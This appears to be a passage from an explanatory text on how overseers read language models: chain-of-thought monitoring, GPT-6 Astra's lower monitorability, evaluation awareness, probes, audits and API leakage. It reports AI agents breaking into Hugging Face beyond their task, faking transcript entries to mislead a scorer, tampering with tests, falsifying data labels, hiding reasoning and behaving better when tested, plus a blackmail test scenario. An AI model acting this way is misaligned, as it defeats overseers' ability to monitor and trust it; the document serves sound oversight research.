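Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, measured how strongly each input token influences a Mamba model. Their score combines how much the token changes the model's hidden state, how long the change lasts and how much of it appears in the output. In the three models they tested, recent tokens had much more influence than earlier ones. Calculating the score requires the model's internal matrices, so only people with access to them can use it.

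### The chain of thought as a measurement

Models write out a chain of thought mainly because it improves their answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a second use for the text, in which another model, called a monitor, reads it and flags anything suspicious. The chain of thought can reveal what the answer alone may not, such as whether a program passes its tests because the model solved the problem or because it tampered with the tests.

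Researchers assess a model's written reasoning for faithfulness and monitorability. *Faithfulness* is the extent to which the reasoning matches the calculation that actually produced the answer. *Monitorability* is how well a monitor can detect one specified property of the model's behaviour, which makes it close to functional observability. If a model writes "I'll change the test so that it passes", a monitor can detect the tampering even though the sentence leaves out most of what the network calculated. A faithful account in private shorthand, however, may be useless to a monitor that cannot read it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that a good result for one does not establish the other.

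To test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, an experimenter can ask the same questions with and without a hint. Suppose a model answers "B" to 20 of 100 questions, and to 60 of them after the prompt mentions that a professor favours B. The hint has changed about 40 answers. If the written reasoning mentions the professor in only 10 of those cases and argues from the facts in the other 30, then in those 30 it has left out something that affected the answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues reported unfaithful explanations in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023).

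Whether an influence appears in a model's text depends partly on whether it affects the final answer or the steps before it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* cites results from the MonitorBench benchmark, in which monitorability was lower when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when a further condition shaped the earlier steps. A hint can change the final answer without appearing in the written reasoning, while a fact the model needs for a long calculation is more likely to appear there.

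*Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety*, a 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, recommends monitoring chains of thought as one part of a strategy for overseeing AI. Gizmodo reports that Jakub Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers were among its authors. The paper's warning about fragility soon became relevant to OpenAI's models.

### The fall in GPT-6 Astra

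OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, stated that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which Astra performed a task and a monitor then answered a question about what Astra had done. One monitor could read only the chain of thought, another only the actions and final answers, and a third could read everything. A monitor's score is the share of real cases it catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears, so shares of 90 and 80 per cent give a score of 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches every real case but scores 0 because it clears no innocent ones.

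Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on chain-of-thought monitoring at most lengths of reasoning, although the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. This was mostly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so. On impossible programming tasks, Astra also often described a workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote more explicitly that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not think this was necessarily deliberate.

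The other monitors gave mixed results. Astra's actions and final answers were easier to judge than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but some of that gain came from flaws in the tests. The monitor that could read everything did worse overall. In one set of health questions, a change to the prompt influenced Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought seemed unrelated to the change. Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. A monitor that reads only the reasoning could therefore miss something stated directly in the answer to the user.

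OpenAI also measured how well a model can follow instructions about its own chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. A high score is a bad sign for monitoring, because a chain of thought that the model can change on request is weaker evidence of its state. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except a history question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near the window, then answered the question correctly.

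When OpenAI told Astra to hide what it was doing, it sometimes escaped detection on tasks that needed little written reasoning, but not on mathematics so hard that it had to write out the steps. OpenAI emphasises that its findings come largely from tests that included such instructions, and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the scores also fell on ordinary tasks, where Astra was not told to hide anything. OpenAI says that if later models continue the trend, it will probably soon be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

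### What weakens the signal

Training that rewards or punishes what a chain of thought says can make the text less reliable as evidence of the model's behaviour. Suppose a model cheats in 10 of 100 attempts and admits it in writing every time. A training program then penalises every chain of thought that mentions cheating, and afterwards none does. The model may have stopped cheating, or it may still cheat in 10 attempts without mentioning it. Either way, it avoids the penalty, and monitoring the chain of thought cannot show which has happened. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) describes this danger.

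Avoiding such penalties may not be enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra, but the model's control over its chain of thought still increased during training. OpenAI has not established why, but it found that the increase coincided with a growing ability to solve problems without writing anything.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used competition mathematics to measure how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. It rated problems by how long they take a person, then estimated the length at which a model that must answer immediately solves half of them. That length was 30.9 minutes for Astra, more than eight times the 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. OpenAI has no plans to offer Astra with its reasoning switched off,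 but a model that can do more without writing can also leave more out of the reasoning it does write.

If a task requires written steps, the text should contain the information a monitor needs, because the model has nowhere else to keep its intermediate results. This is the best argument for relying on the chain of thought to monitor difficult and dangerous tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) disputes that the need for written steps is sufficient. Astra's bland descriptions of its workarounds suggest one way monitoring could fail, since a model can write down a step in words that do not lead the monitor to flag it.

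The design of a network also affects how much it has to write. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a *looped Transformer*, a network that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can calculate more before it produces a token. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies would take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes did not cause Astra's increased control over its chain of thought.

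Checking observability with Theorem 1 would not reveal this development. The theorem holds for any network, so if the loops start afresh for every token, the text still determines the window exactly, however much the network calculates between tokens. The model would remain observable in that sense even as its text revealed less and less about how it reached its answers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which leading models stop using a chain of thought and this source of evidence disappears.

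Outsiders often don't see a model's raw chain of thought. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic offers a setting that returns it, while OpenAI's reasoning models return only a summary. A summary can omit a sentence that a monitor needs, and the reader can't check it against the original. AISI also found that up to 80 per cent of summaries were missing when Astra worked on long simulated security tasks. It had intended to use summaries for monitoring and warned that such gaps could undermine the method.

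In its own evaluation, AISI could read Astra's raw reasoning and understood most of it. But Astra wrote in a more compressed style than earlier models and used more unclear phrases. Some would probably make sense to a reader who knew the context.

### Signs that a model expects a test

A chain of thought sometimes includes a remark that the task may be a test. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. If a model's good behaviour in a test depends on recognising the test, it is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use, as with Volkswagen's software.

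Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined a nearly final version of Astra. OpenAI reports that, at a high reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples and GPT-5.5's in 27.7 per cent. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 50.6 per cent.

Astra otherwise did well in Apollo's tests. In a simulated research task, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo still concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was safe, because its text so often referred to being tested and Apollo had only three days to test it.

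OpenAI tried to make a test more like real use. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce the next turn with simulated tools. A monitor found serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8 per cent. The figure for the original conversations, which came from several models, was 0.76 per cent.

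To check whether this explained the improvement, OpenAI set aside every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. The check is useful, but it removes only the tasks where a model wrote down its suspicion. Any tasks where a model may have recognised a test without writing anything remain in the sample, and Astra can do more without writing than its predecessor could.

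A model's written suspicion that it is in a simulation can also be wrong. AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies stated that real parts of their surroundings were simulated, and then acted outside their scope. In AISI's simulated security tasks, Astra frequently considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes took actions outside the scope of the task. Given the earlier incidents, these suspicions don't establish that Astra would have stayed within scope in a real network. AISI is running further experiments to find out how much Astra's statements about simulation affect what it does.

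### Reconstructing motives after an incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on computer-security tasks when hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later let three outside investigators, two from the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, study the records at its offices for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR tried to work out from text why the agents acted as they did.

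The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged, and around 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought. The messages and reasoning suggested that many agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer for their test worked. These agents had impossible tasks and had already found a way to produce the expected answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not set up any such check. The break-in alone suggested that the agents were looking for the test answers, and an investigator who saw nothing else could hardly have guessed that they were acting on a false belief about the scorer.

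METR also found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. Their reasoning referred to the value of the shared research and to helping the other agents. These conclusions are more credible because the agents' messages, reasoning and actions are consistent with one another. For example, if the agents already had the answers, they would have had little to gain by stealing them.

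The agents had also tried to alter their own records to mislead the scorer. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries for some actions. All the false entries METR found were small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. The agents showed little interest in changing their chain of thought, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on the content of their reasoning. If so, that restraint helped preserve the evidence the investigators later used.

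The transcripts were also difficult to review because many ran to millions of tokens. Two million tokens are roughly 1.5 million words, which would take a person about 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. METR therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. These assistants made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described an episode without making clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR did not catch the assistants lying but was not confident that it would have noticed.

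METR could not question the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use. The investigators had to rely on the record, like an outsider who can watch a machine but not press its buttons. They started work on 29 July, 16 days after the attack ended.

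## Reading a language model's activations

METR's investigators worked from text. Engineers who have a model's weights can also record its activations, which in control terms amounts to adding sensors. The weights and the full text determine these readings, but the readings may include something the network has computed that does not appear in the text. For example, a prompt about "the animal that spins webs" does not contain the word "spider", but an engineer may be able to find it in the activations before the model writes anything.

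As with the fully readable network, someone still has to work out what the readings mean.

### How a linear probe works

A *linear probe* is a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant to produce a score. Suppose an engineer wants a probe that detects requests for help with a cyberattack. She collects labeled examples of these requests and of harmless ones. She runs the language model on all of them and records the activations at one layer, often near the middle of the network. A program then adjusts the probe's weights, but not the language model's, until the scores separate the two groups as well as possible.

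For example, suppose the layer has only two activations. Two attacks give (3, 1) and (5, 4), and two harmless requests give (1, 2) and (4, 6). Neither activation alone separates the groups, but the first minus the second does, giving 2 and 1 for the attacks and −1 and −2 for the harmless requests. The probe's weights are 1 and −1, a pair engineers call its *direction*. A new request with activations of (6, 3) scores 3, so the probe flags it.

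A real layer has thousands of activations, and the groups usually overlap, so the engineer must choose a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. She then tests the probe on examples it wasn't trained on.

### What the output already shows

A probe that passes this test may still give the engineer no new information. Suppose she wants to predict a model's mistakes. If the model's highest probability for any next token is only 10 per cent, she can tell from the probabilities alone that a mistake is likely. Confident errors are harder to predict, as when a model gives "Paris" a probability of 90 per cent and the right word is "Lyon".

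In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, a preprint, the independent researcher Carmichael (2026) measured how much a probe adds to simpler ways of predicting a model's *loss* on each token of ordinary text. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Carmichael first predicted the loss from the model's confidence (its highest probability) and the overall size of its activations. A token got the label 1 if its actual loss was higher than predicted, such as 3 when the prediction was 2, and 0 if it was lower. Carmichael then trained the probe on these labels.

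Carmichael then calculated the rank correlation between the probe's scores and the loss, after removing from both whatever confidence and activation size could account for. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists put the items in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For GPT-2, the correlation was 0.514 before this correction and 0.289 after it. Across 14 models, the correction removed 60.3 per cent of the correlation on average, and between 43.8 and 75.8 per cent for individual models. On average, therefore, more than half of the probes' apparent information about errors was available from the output.

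How much remains depends on what else the engineer takes from the output. For GPT-2, the figure fell from 0.289 to 0.211 when Carmichael also controlled for the spread of the model's probabilities. A stricter check, which controlled for everything a small network could learn about the loss from the model's last layer, left about 0.14.

Carmichael calls the corrected correlation the model's *observability*. It measures how well a linear formula applied to one layer predicts the loss on each token, beyond what confidence and activation size explain. This is much narrower than Kalman's property. It doesn't measure whether the model's reasoning is sound or its statements are true. A low value also doesn't mean that the model's state is hidden, because the engineer can still record every activation.

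Carmichael also reports that a probe trained on ordinary text caught errors in question-answering tasks that confidence missed. In seven of nine combinations of model and task, errors that only the probe caught made up 10.9 to 13.4 per cent of all errors when each monitor flagged 20 per cent of the cases.

This may be less useful than it sounds, because random flags also catch some errors that confidence misses. If confidence misses five-eighths of the errors, random flags on 20 per cent of the cases will catch a fifth of those, or one in eight of all errors. Carmichael did not calculate a random baseline for the question-answering tasks, but he did for GPT-2 on ordinary text. With flags on 20 per cent of the tokens, the probe caught 14.9 per cent of all errors when counting only those that confidence missed, and random flags would have caught 13.0 per cent. With flags on 10 per cent of the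 tokens, the figures were 10.8 and 8.1. The probe therefore added only two or three percentage points in this test.

The probe performed close to chance on fluent falsehoods. Given one true and one false answer, it would pick out the false one 50, 57 and 56 per cent of the time for three models, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### A signal that training can erase

How much a probe can read also varies between models. Carmichael compared the Pythia models, whose developers trained them on nearly the same text and by nearly the same method so that researchers could study the effects of size and design. Six designs had corrected correlations between 0.21 and 0.38. The three runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads (the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens) had correlations of about 0.10, although one of these models was 3.5 times as large as another. Neither more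 complicated probes nor reading other layers restored the signal.

Saved copies from the training of two Pythia models show that the signal was there at first:

| Model | Layers and heads | Early in training | At the end | Final perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 16 and 8 | 0.315 | 0.246 | 20.6 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 and 16 | 0.297 | 0.106 | 18.4 |

*Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. In both models, the signal almost vanished partway through training. It came back in the smaller model but recovered only briefly in the larger one, which ended up predicting text better. A developer who watched only perplexity would have seen both models improve steadily.

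These results don't fully support the paper's title. The comparison rests on a few models, and it can't separate the effect of layer count from that of head count, because no other Pythia model has 24 layers or 16 heads. Training matters as well, because Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads but scored 0.313 and 0.093. The largest model Carmichael tested had 32 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for the largest commercial models. An engineer with a working probe for one model has to test it again on the next, even if the next model is better at everything else.

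### Monitors in use

Companies already use probes to detect misuse, mainly because the language model computes its activations anyway and the probe adds only a small calculation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google runs in Gemini.

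Kramár and colleagues' simplest probe scored every token and averaged the scores, which fails when an attack is a small part of a long prompt. If ten consecutive attack tokens score 5 each and 990 tokens of harmless code score −1 each, the average is −0.94, and a probe with a threshold of 0 misses the attack. The probe they selected averages the scores within a moving window of ten tokens and takes the highest result, which is 5 in this example.

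They compared both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that they instructed to classify the same prompts:

| | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on short, harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
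| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Missed attacks disguised in a story | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The selected probe did about as well as the language model on short attacks, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It did much worse when the attacker built up to the request gradually or disguised it. These results come from test sets, and Kramár and colleagues suspect that some of the labels are wrong.

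Even a low rate of false alarms matters when attacks are rare. Suppose a million ordinary short prompts arrive along with 100 short attacks. At the rates in the table, the selected probe catches about 91 attacks and raises 7,000 false alarms, so only about one flagged prompt in 78 is an attack. A company could hardly refuse every prompt the probe flags. Kramár and colleagues found it better to accept the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and pass the uncertain cases to a language model. When about 8 per cent of prompts were passed on, the combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone, although the uncertainty in these figures is large.

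Anthropic built a similar arrangement to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran it in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. A linear probe checked every exchange and sent about 5.5 per cent to a second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent of all exchanges. These figures do not measure how many flagged exchanges were harmful or how many harmful exchanges the system missed.

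The evidence on missed attacks comes from people Anthropic paid to try to break the system. In roughly 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, they found one serious way round it. In a separate test on about 7,000 recorded attempts against an earlier model, a probe that read all the layers missed about 1.4 per cent of them. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe and the second classifier tended to make different mistakes, which is one reason for using both.

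Both companies' monitors look for facts about a conversation that an expert reader could check, so their success does not show that a probe can detect something a model conceals. Training pressure can undermine probes as well as the chain of thought. Carmichael cites work from 2025 in which models learned to evade monitors of their activations.

### What a probe finds and what a model uses

Suppose the learned controller for the water tank copies the true water level into an activation whose outgoing weights are all zero. A probe can read the level there exactly, but the heater depends on a different activation, which holds a wrong estimate. The probe will correctly show an empty tank while the controller keeps heating it.

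A probe that reads activations the model doesn't use can still be useful, depending on what the overseer wants. She can use it to monitor the water level, but she needs to look at different activations to predict or change what the controller will do next. Such a probe can also work as a misuse monitor, which has to recognise an attack whether or not the model's reply depends on the same activations.

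*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how neural networks work, lists further ways in which an accurate probe can mislead. The probe may detect something that merely accompanies the wanted property, such as how common a word is when the aim is to tell nouns from verbs. Such a probe can also fail as a gauge on texts where the two no longer go together. A probe with enough adjustable weights can also find a pattern in noise.

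An experimenter can test whether a model uses the information a probe reads by changing the activations along the probe's direction and observing the output. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) did this in two models that handle both images and text, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Probes on the full activations were at least 99.9 per cent accurate in both models, but changing the activations had the expected selective effect only in Chameleon-7B.

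*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a model's activations into features and ranked them by how much weight a probe gave them, then by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "true" and "false". The two rankings had little in common. Removing the features that ranked high in both reversed the model's answer much more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on.

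The objection is sound, but it applies to particular probes, not to probing in general. An engineer can choose among candidate probes by their effect on the model, not just their accuracy. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) selected probes this way, using a fitting method that discourages large weights, and found that the selected probes mostly pointed in directions the network used.

An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret than one that does. If two components of a network can each do the same job, removing either one alone changes nothing, so an experimenter who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Language models contain such backups. Testing pairs as well would reveal them, but 100 components would require 4,950 additional tests.

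### Unspoken words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for concepts that a model could put into words but had not. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, needs no labelled examples. For each token in the model's vocabulary, it calculates how a small change in a layer's activations would alter the chance that the model produces that token, now or later in the text. Averaging these results over 1,000 prompts gives one direction per token. An engineer can then score any set of activations against these directions and list the tokens that score highest.

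For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list of words read from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, changing nothing else, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that required an unstated step like this, a swap produced the intended new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

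The "spider" direction might have worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8". To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the unstated step with swapping the answer itself. Swapping the unstated step took effect in earlier layers, as expected if the model identifies the animal before it computes the number of legs.

They also tested ordinary probes for the unstated step, splitting each probe's direction into a part made of these word directions and a remainder. The word part made up only about 10 to 15 per cent of the probe, but swapping it alone changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When they held the relevant word directions fixed, swapping the remainder worked in only 6 per cent of trials. Most of what these probes picked up therefore had little influence on the answer.

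A concept read from a model's activations can affect its output on one task and not on another. When a model was given a passage in Spanish, its activations contained "Spanish" whatever the task. Replacing this with "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked to name the passage's language. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish, so it evidently also represented the language in another form that the swap did not change.

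A model can also use a fact that doesn't appear on the list. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared. Numbers did appear when it was asked how long a line was. An overseer therefore can't treat a missing word as proof that the model isn't using the concept.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to a staged test in which an AI assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. The method found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in its activations, and the model wrote that the situation was a test in 71 per cent of runs. After the researchers removed the directions for such words, it said so in 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. This goes further than counting remarks in a chain of thought,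 because it indicates that recognising the test contributed to the good behaviour. Recognising the test was not the main reason, since the model still refused in 93 per cent of the altered runs, often on the ground that blackmail is wrong.

A person still has to interpret the words in context. Gurnee and colleagues take "fake" as recognition of a test in one case. The word also appeared when a model had decided to invent a software bug, which they take as a sign of the model's own deception, and when another model had received fabricated search results, which they take as a judgement about someone else's deception. Each interpretation is plausible, but it comes from the context, not the word alone. An automatic alarm for "fake" would treat an honest model that spots a fraud in the same way as a model that commits one.

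The method covers only part of what a network computes. It finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The word directions account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that all strategic reasoning passes through these directions, and they suggest that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass them.

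### Acting on a reading

An engineer who can change activations can use a probe to steer a model as well as to monitor it. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026), another independent preprint, therefore treats interpreting a network as a measurement problem and borrows terms from control theory. An estimate becomes an *observer* when it guides an intervention, and the question is then how much its errors worsen the result.

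Erramilli needed a model whose correct internal estimate was known, so he trained a small network on tokens from two independent random processes. Each process has a hidden state that changes over time, and the exact odds for that state can be calculated after every token. A controller had to steer one hidden state without disturbing the other. Erramilli tried ten observers of varying quality with the same controller and the same method of changing the activations. Worse observers gave worse control, with a rank correlation of 0.95 between estimation error and control error.

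In a second test, the observer mixed the target with half of the other quantity, and the controller pushed in a similarly mixed direction. The error in the target fell from 25.02 without control to 4.81, close to the 3.56 that a controller with the exact target achieved. But the movement of the other quantity more than doubled, from 0.037 to 0.079. Someone who checked only the target would have called this a success. They would have made the same mistake with the controller that held the sum of Kalman's two units at zero while the difference between them grew. The test changed both the observer and the direction of the push, so it does not show how much of the side effect came from bad measurement.

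A linear probe sometimes gave slightly better control than the exact odds did. Erramilli explains that the controller acts on the estimate inside the network, which can differ from the true odds, and the probe may match that estimate more closely. Overseers may therefore need different probes for learning the truth about the world and for predicting the model.

Erramilli did all of this in a small network with artificial data, because in ordinary language tasks nobody knows what a model's true internal estimate is.

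### Facts without labels

The same difficulty limits probes in general, since a probe can be no more trustworthy than the labels used to test it. Security experts supplied the labels for cyberattacks. Anthropic trained its probe on another classifier's outputs, which is convenient but can pass that classifier's mistakes on to the probe. Carmichael needed no separate labeling, because the next token in the text shows whether the model predicted it well. These labels are plentiful and exact, but they measure prediction error rather than falsehood, which may be why the probe failed on fluent false statements.

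Labels for deception are weakest where an overseer most needs them, because lies a model tells on instruction may differ from those it tells unprompted. Carmichael cites a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which deception probes separated deceptive from honest replies almost perfectly in some tests, but sometimes responded to the topic of deception when the model was not deceiving anyone.

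Interventions help with part of this problem by showing that a direction affects what the model does, and the Jacobian lens can suggest a direction that nobody had labelled. But steering a model successfully does not prove what the direction represents, as Erramilli points out. If pushing along a supposed "deception" direction makes a model lie more often, the direction might represent deception, fiction or doing what the user seems to want. To tell which, the experimenter needs cases where some of these are present and others are absent, such as an honest summary of a novel about a swindler, or a lie that the user has not asked for. To identify such a lie, she again has to know when the model is lying.

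## What outsiders can learn about a closed system

The owner of a closed language model can train probes on its activations, while most users see only its answers. In Kalman's terms, they have different sensors. If a cart's owner can read its position sensor and a customer can read only its speedometer, the cart is observable to the owner but not to the customer. A court that obtains the owner's position log a year later can work out where the cart was and how fast it was going, but it is too late to stop the cart.

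People can have different models of the same machine. The owner knows when the motor ran, but a customer who doesn't know this may think the track slopes.

### A ladder of access

An *audit* of an AI system is a structured examination of its risks and how well it meets stated requirements. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies audits by what the auditor can access. *Black-box access* lets her choose inputs and read outputs. *Grey-box access* adds some internal information, such as token probabilities or some of the activations. *White-box access* gives her the whole model, including the weights, and lets her train it further, which is called *fine-tuning*. *Outside-the-box access* covers records about the model, such as the training data and the developer's own test results.

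| Access | What an examiner can infer |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | How the model behaves on the inputs she tries |
| Output probabilities | How close it came to behaving differently on those inputs |
| Activations | Which facts about an input a probe can read from the network |
| Weights | Which inputs are likely to make it fail, which activations affect its answers, and what it can do after further training |
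| Training and deployment records | Where a fault may have come from, what the developer knew, and how people use the model |

Output probabilities help most with rare failures. Suppose a model's first token settles whether it refuses a dangerous request, and the model complies once in 10,000 tries. An examiner who sends the request 1,000 times and reads only the answers has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the model comply. If she can see the probabilities, a single try shows her the 0.01 per cent chance of compliance. At that rate, the model will comply about 100 times if people send the request a million times.

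An examiner who has the weights can calculate a *gradient*, which shows how a small change in each part of the input would affect the output. For an image classifier that takes 10,000 pixel values, one calculation backwards through the network gives all 10,000 effects. Without the weights, she could estimate them by changing one value at a time, but this would take 10,001 queries, and she would have to repeat them after every step towards an image that fools the classifier. The advantage is smaller for language models, because words cannot change by a tiny amount. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks on these models.

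Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model's refusals normally hide. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. An examiner who sees only refusals cannot tell whether the model lacks dangerous knowledge or has it but does not reveal it. The difference matters if someone might steal the weights, or if the company lets customers fine-tune the model.

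The records in the last row of the table do not include everything in the rows above. For example, someone who has only the records cannot run the model. But the records can show which warnings the developer ignored, which the weights cannot. The Dutch data protection regulator learned from scorecards how the benefits model used nationality.

### Audits with outputs only

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A system has too many possible inputs to try them all, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. She will probably miss a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger such as an odd phrase that switches the model to different behaviour. She also can't study the parts of a system separately. If a filter blocks a model's dangerous answers before they reach her, the model and the filter together may look safe even though the model alone is not.

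A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. When an auditor finds a failure, she can learn little about its cause from the model's outputs. The developer can train the model on the failed examples, but this may not fix the problem on other inputs.

Casper and colleagues give the example of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor who suspects that a model flatters users' political views can compare its answers to conservatives and liberals, but only in conversations she thinks to test. With access to the model's activations, she can train a probe to tell the two groups apart. Casper and colleagues reason that if no probe can do this, that is stronger evidence that the model will not treat the groups differently. The evidence still depends on how good the probe is, because a model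 can use information that a particular method fails to find.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access. Queries give evidence about the system itself, whereas documents about a model describe what its developer did. Querying works regardless of the system's internals, and an auditor can easily repeat a query. According to the paper, the results are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice, but this holds only if the company gives the auditor the same system as its customers and the system behaves the same way when it recognises a test. GPT-6 Astra often remarks on being evaluated, which makes the second condition doubtful for recent models.

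The two papers are compatible, since a minimum may not be enough, and real evaluations often fall between the categories. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire. Access to a version without the usual safeguards would partly address the objection about filters. OpenAI did not list activations or weights among the things it supplied, and its communications and legal team had to approve METR's published account.

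### Inferring internals from an interface

Programs use a commercial model through an *API* (application programming interface), which accepts prompts and returns answers. In 2024, researchers showed that some APIs revealed more about a model's internals than their owners probably intended.

The reason is a rank argument like Kalman's. In its last step, a language model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary:

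z = W h

Here h is the list of activations in the last layer, W is a fixed matrix of weights, and z is the list of scores. The number of activations in h is the model's *hidden dimension*, d, which companies usually keep secret. The vocabulary is much larger than d. Every list of scores is a linear combination of the d columns of W, so if an outsider stacks the lists from many prompts into a matrix, its rank never exceeds d.

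Suppose a toy model has four tokens and two activations. On three prompts, it gives the scores (1, 1, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3, 3) and (0, 1, 1, −1). The third list is twice the first minus the second, so the rank stays at 2. If the list from every further prompt is also a combination of the first two, the outsider can conclude that the number of activations, d, is 2 without seeing the activations h or the weights W.

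*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) uses this idea to find the hidden dimension and then recover W. The scores don't fully determine W, because rescaling the weights and activations can leave the scores unchanged.

*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) reports a similar method that an outside overseer could also use to detect updates to a model. The set of score lists that a model can produce works like a signature, which changes when the company changes the weights. The change also indicates, to some extent, what kind of update it was. A regulator who tested a model in March could check whether the company was still running it in June. The paper concludes that closed APIs may give companies "a false sense of security" and finds no obvious fix that would leave the API as useful.

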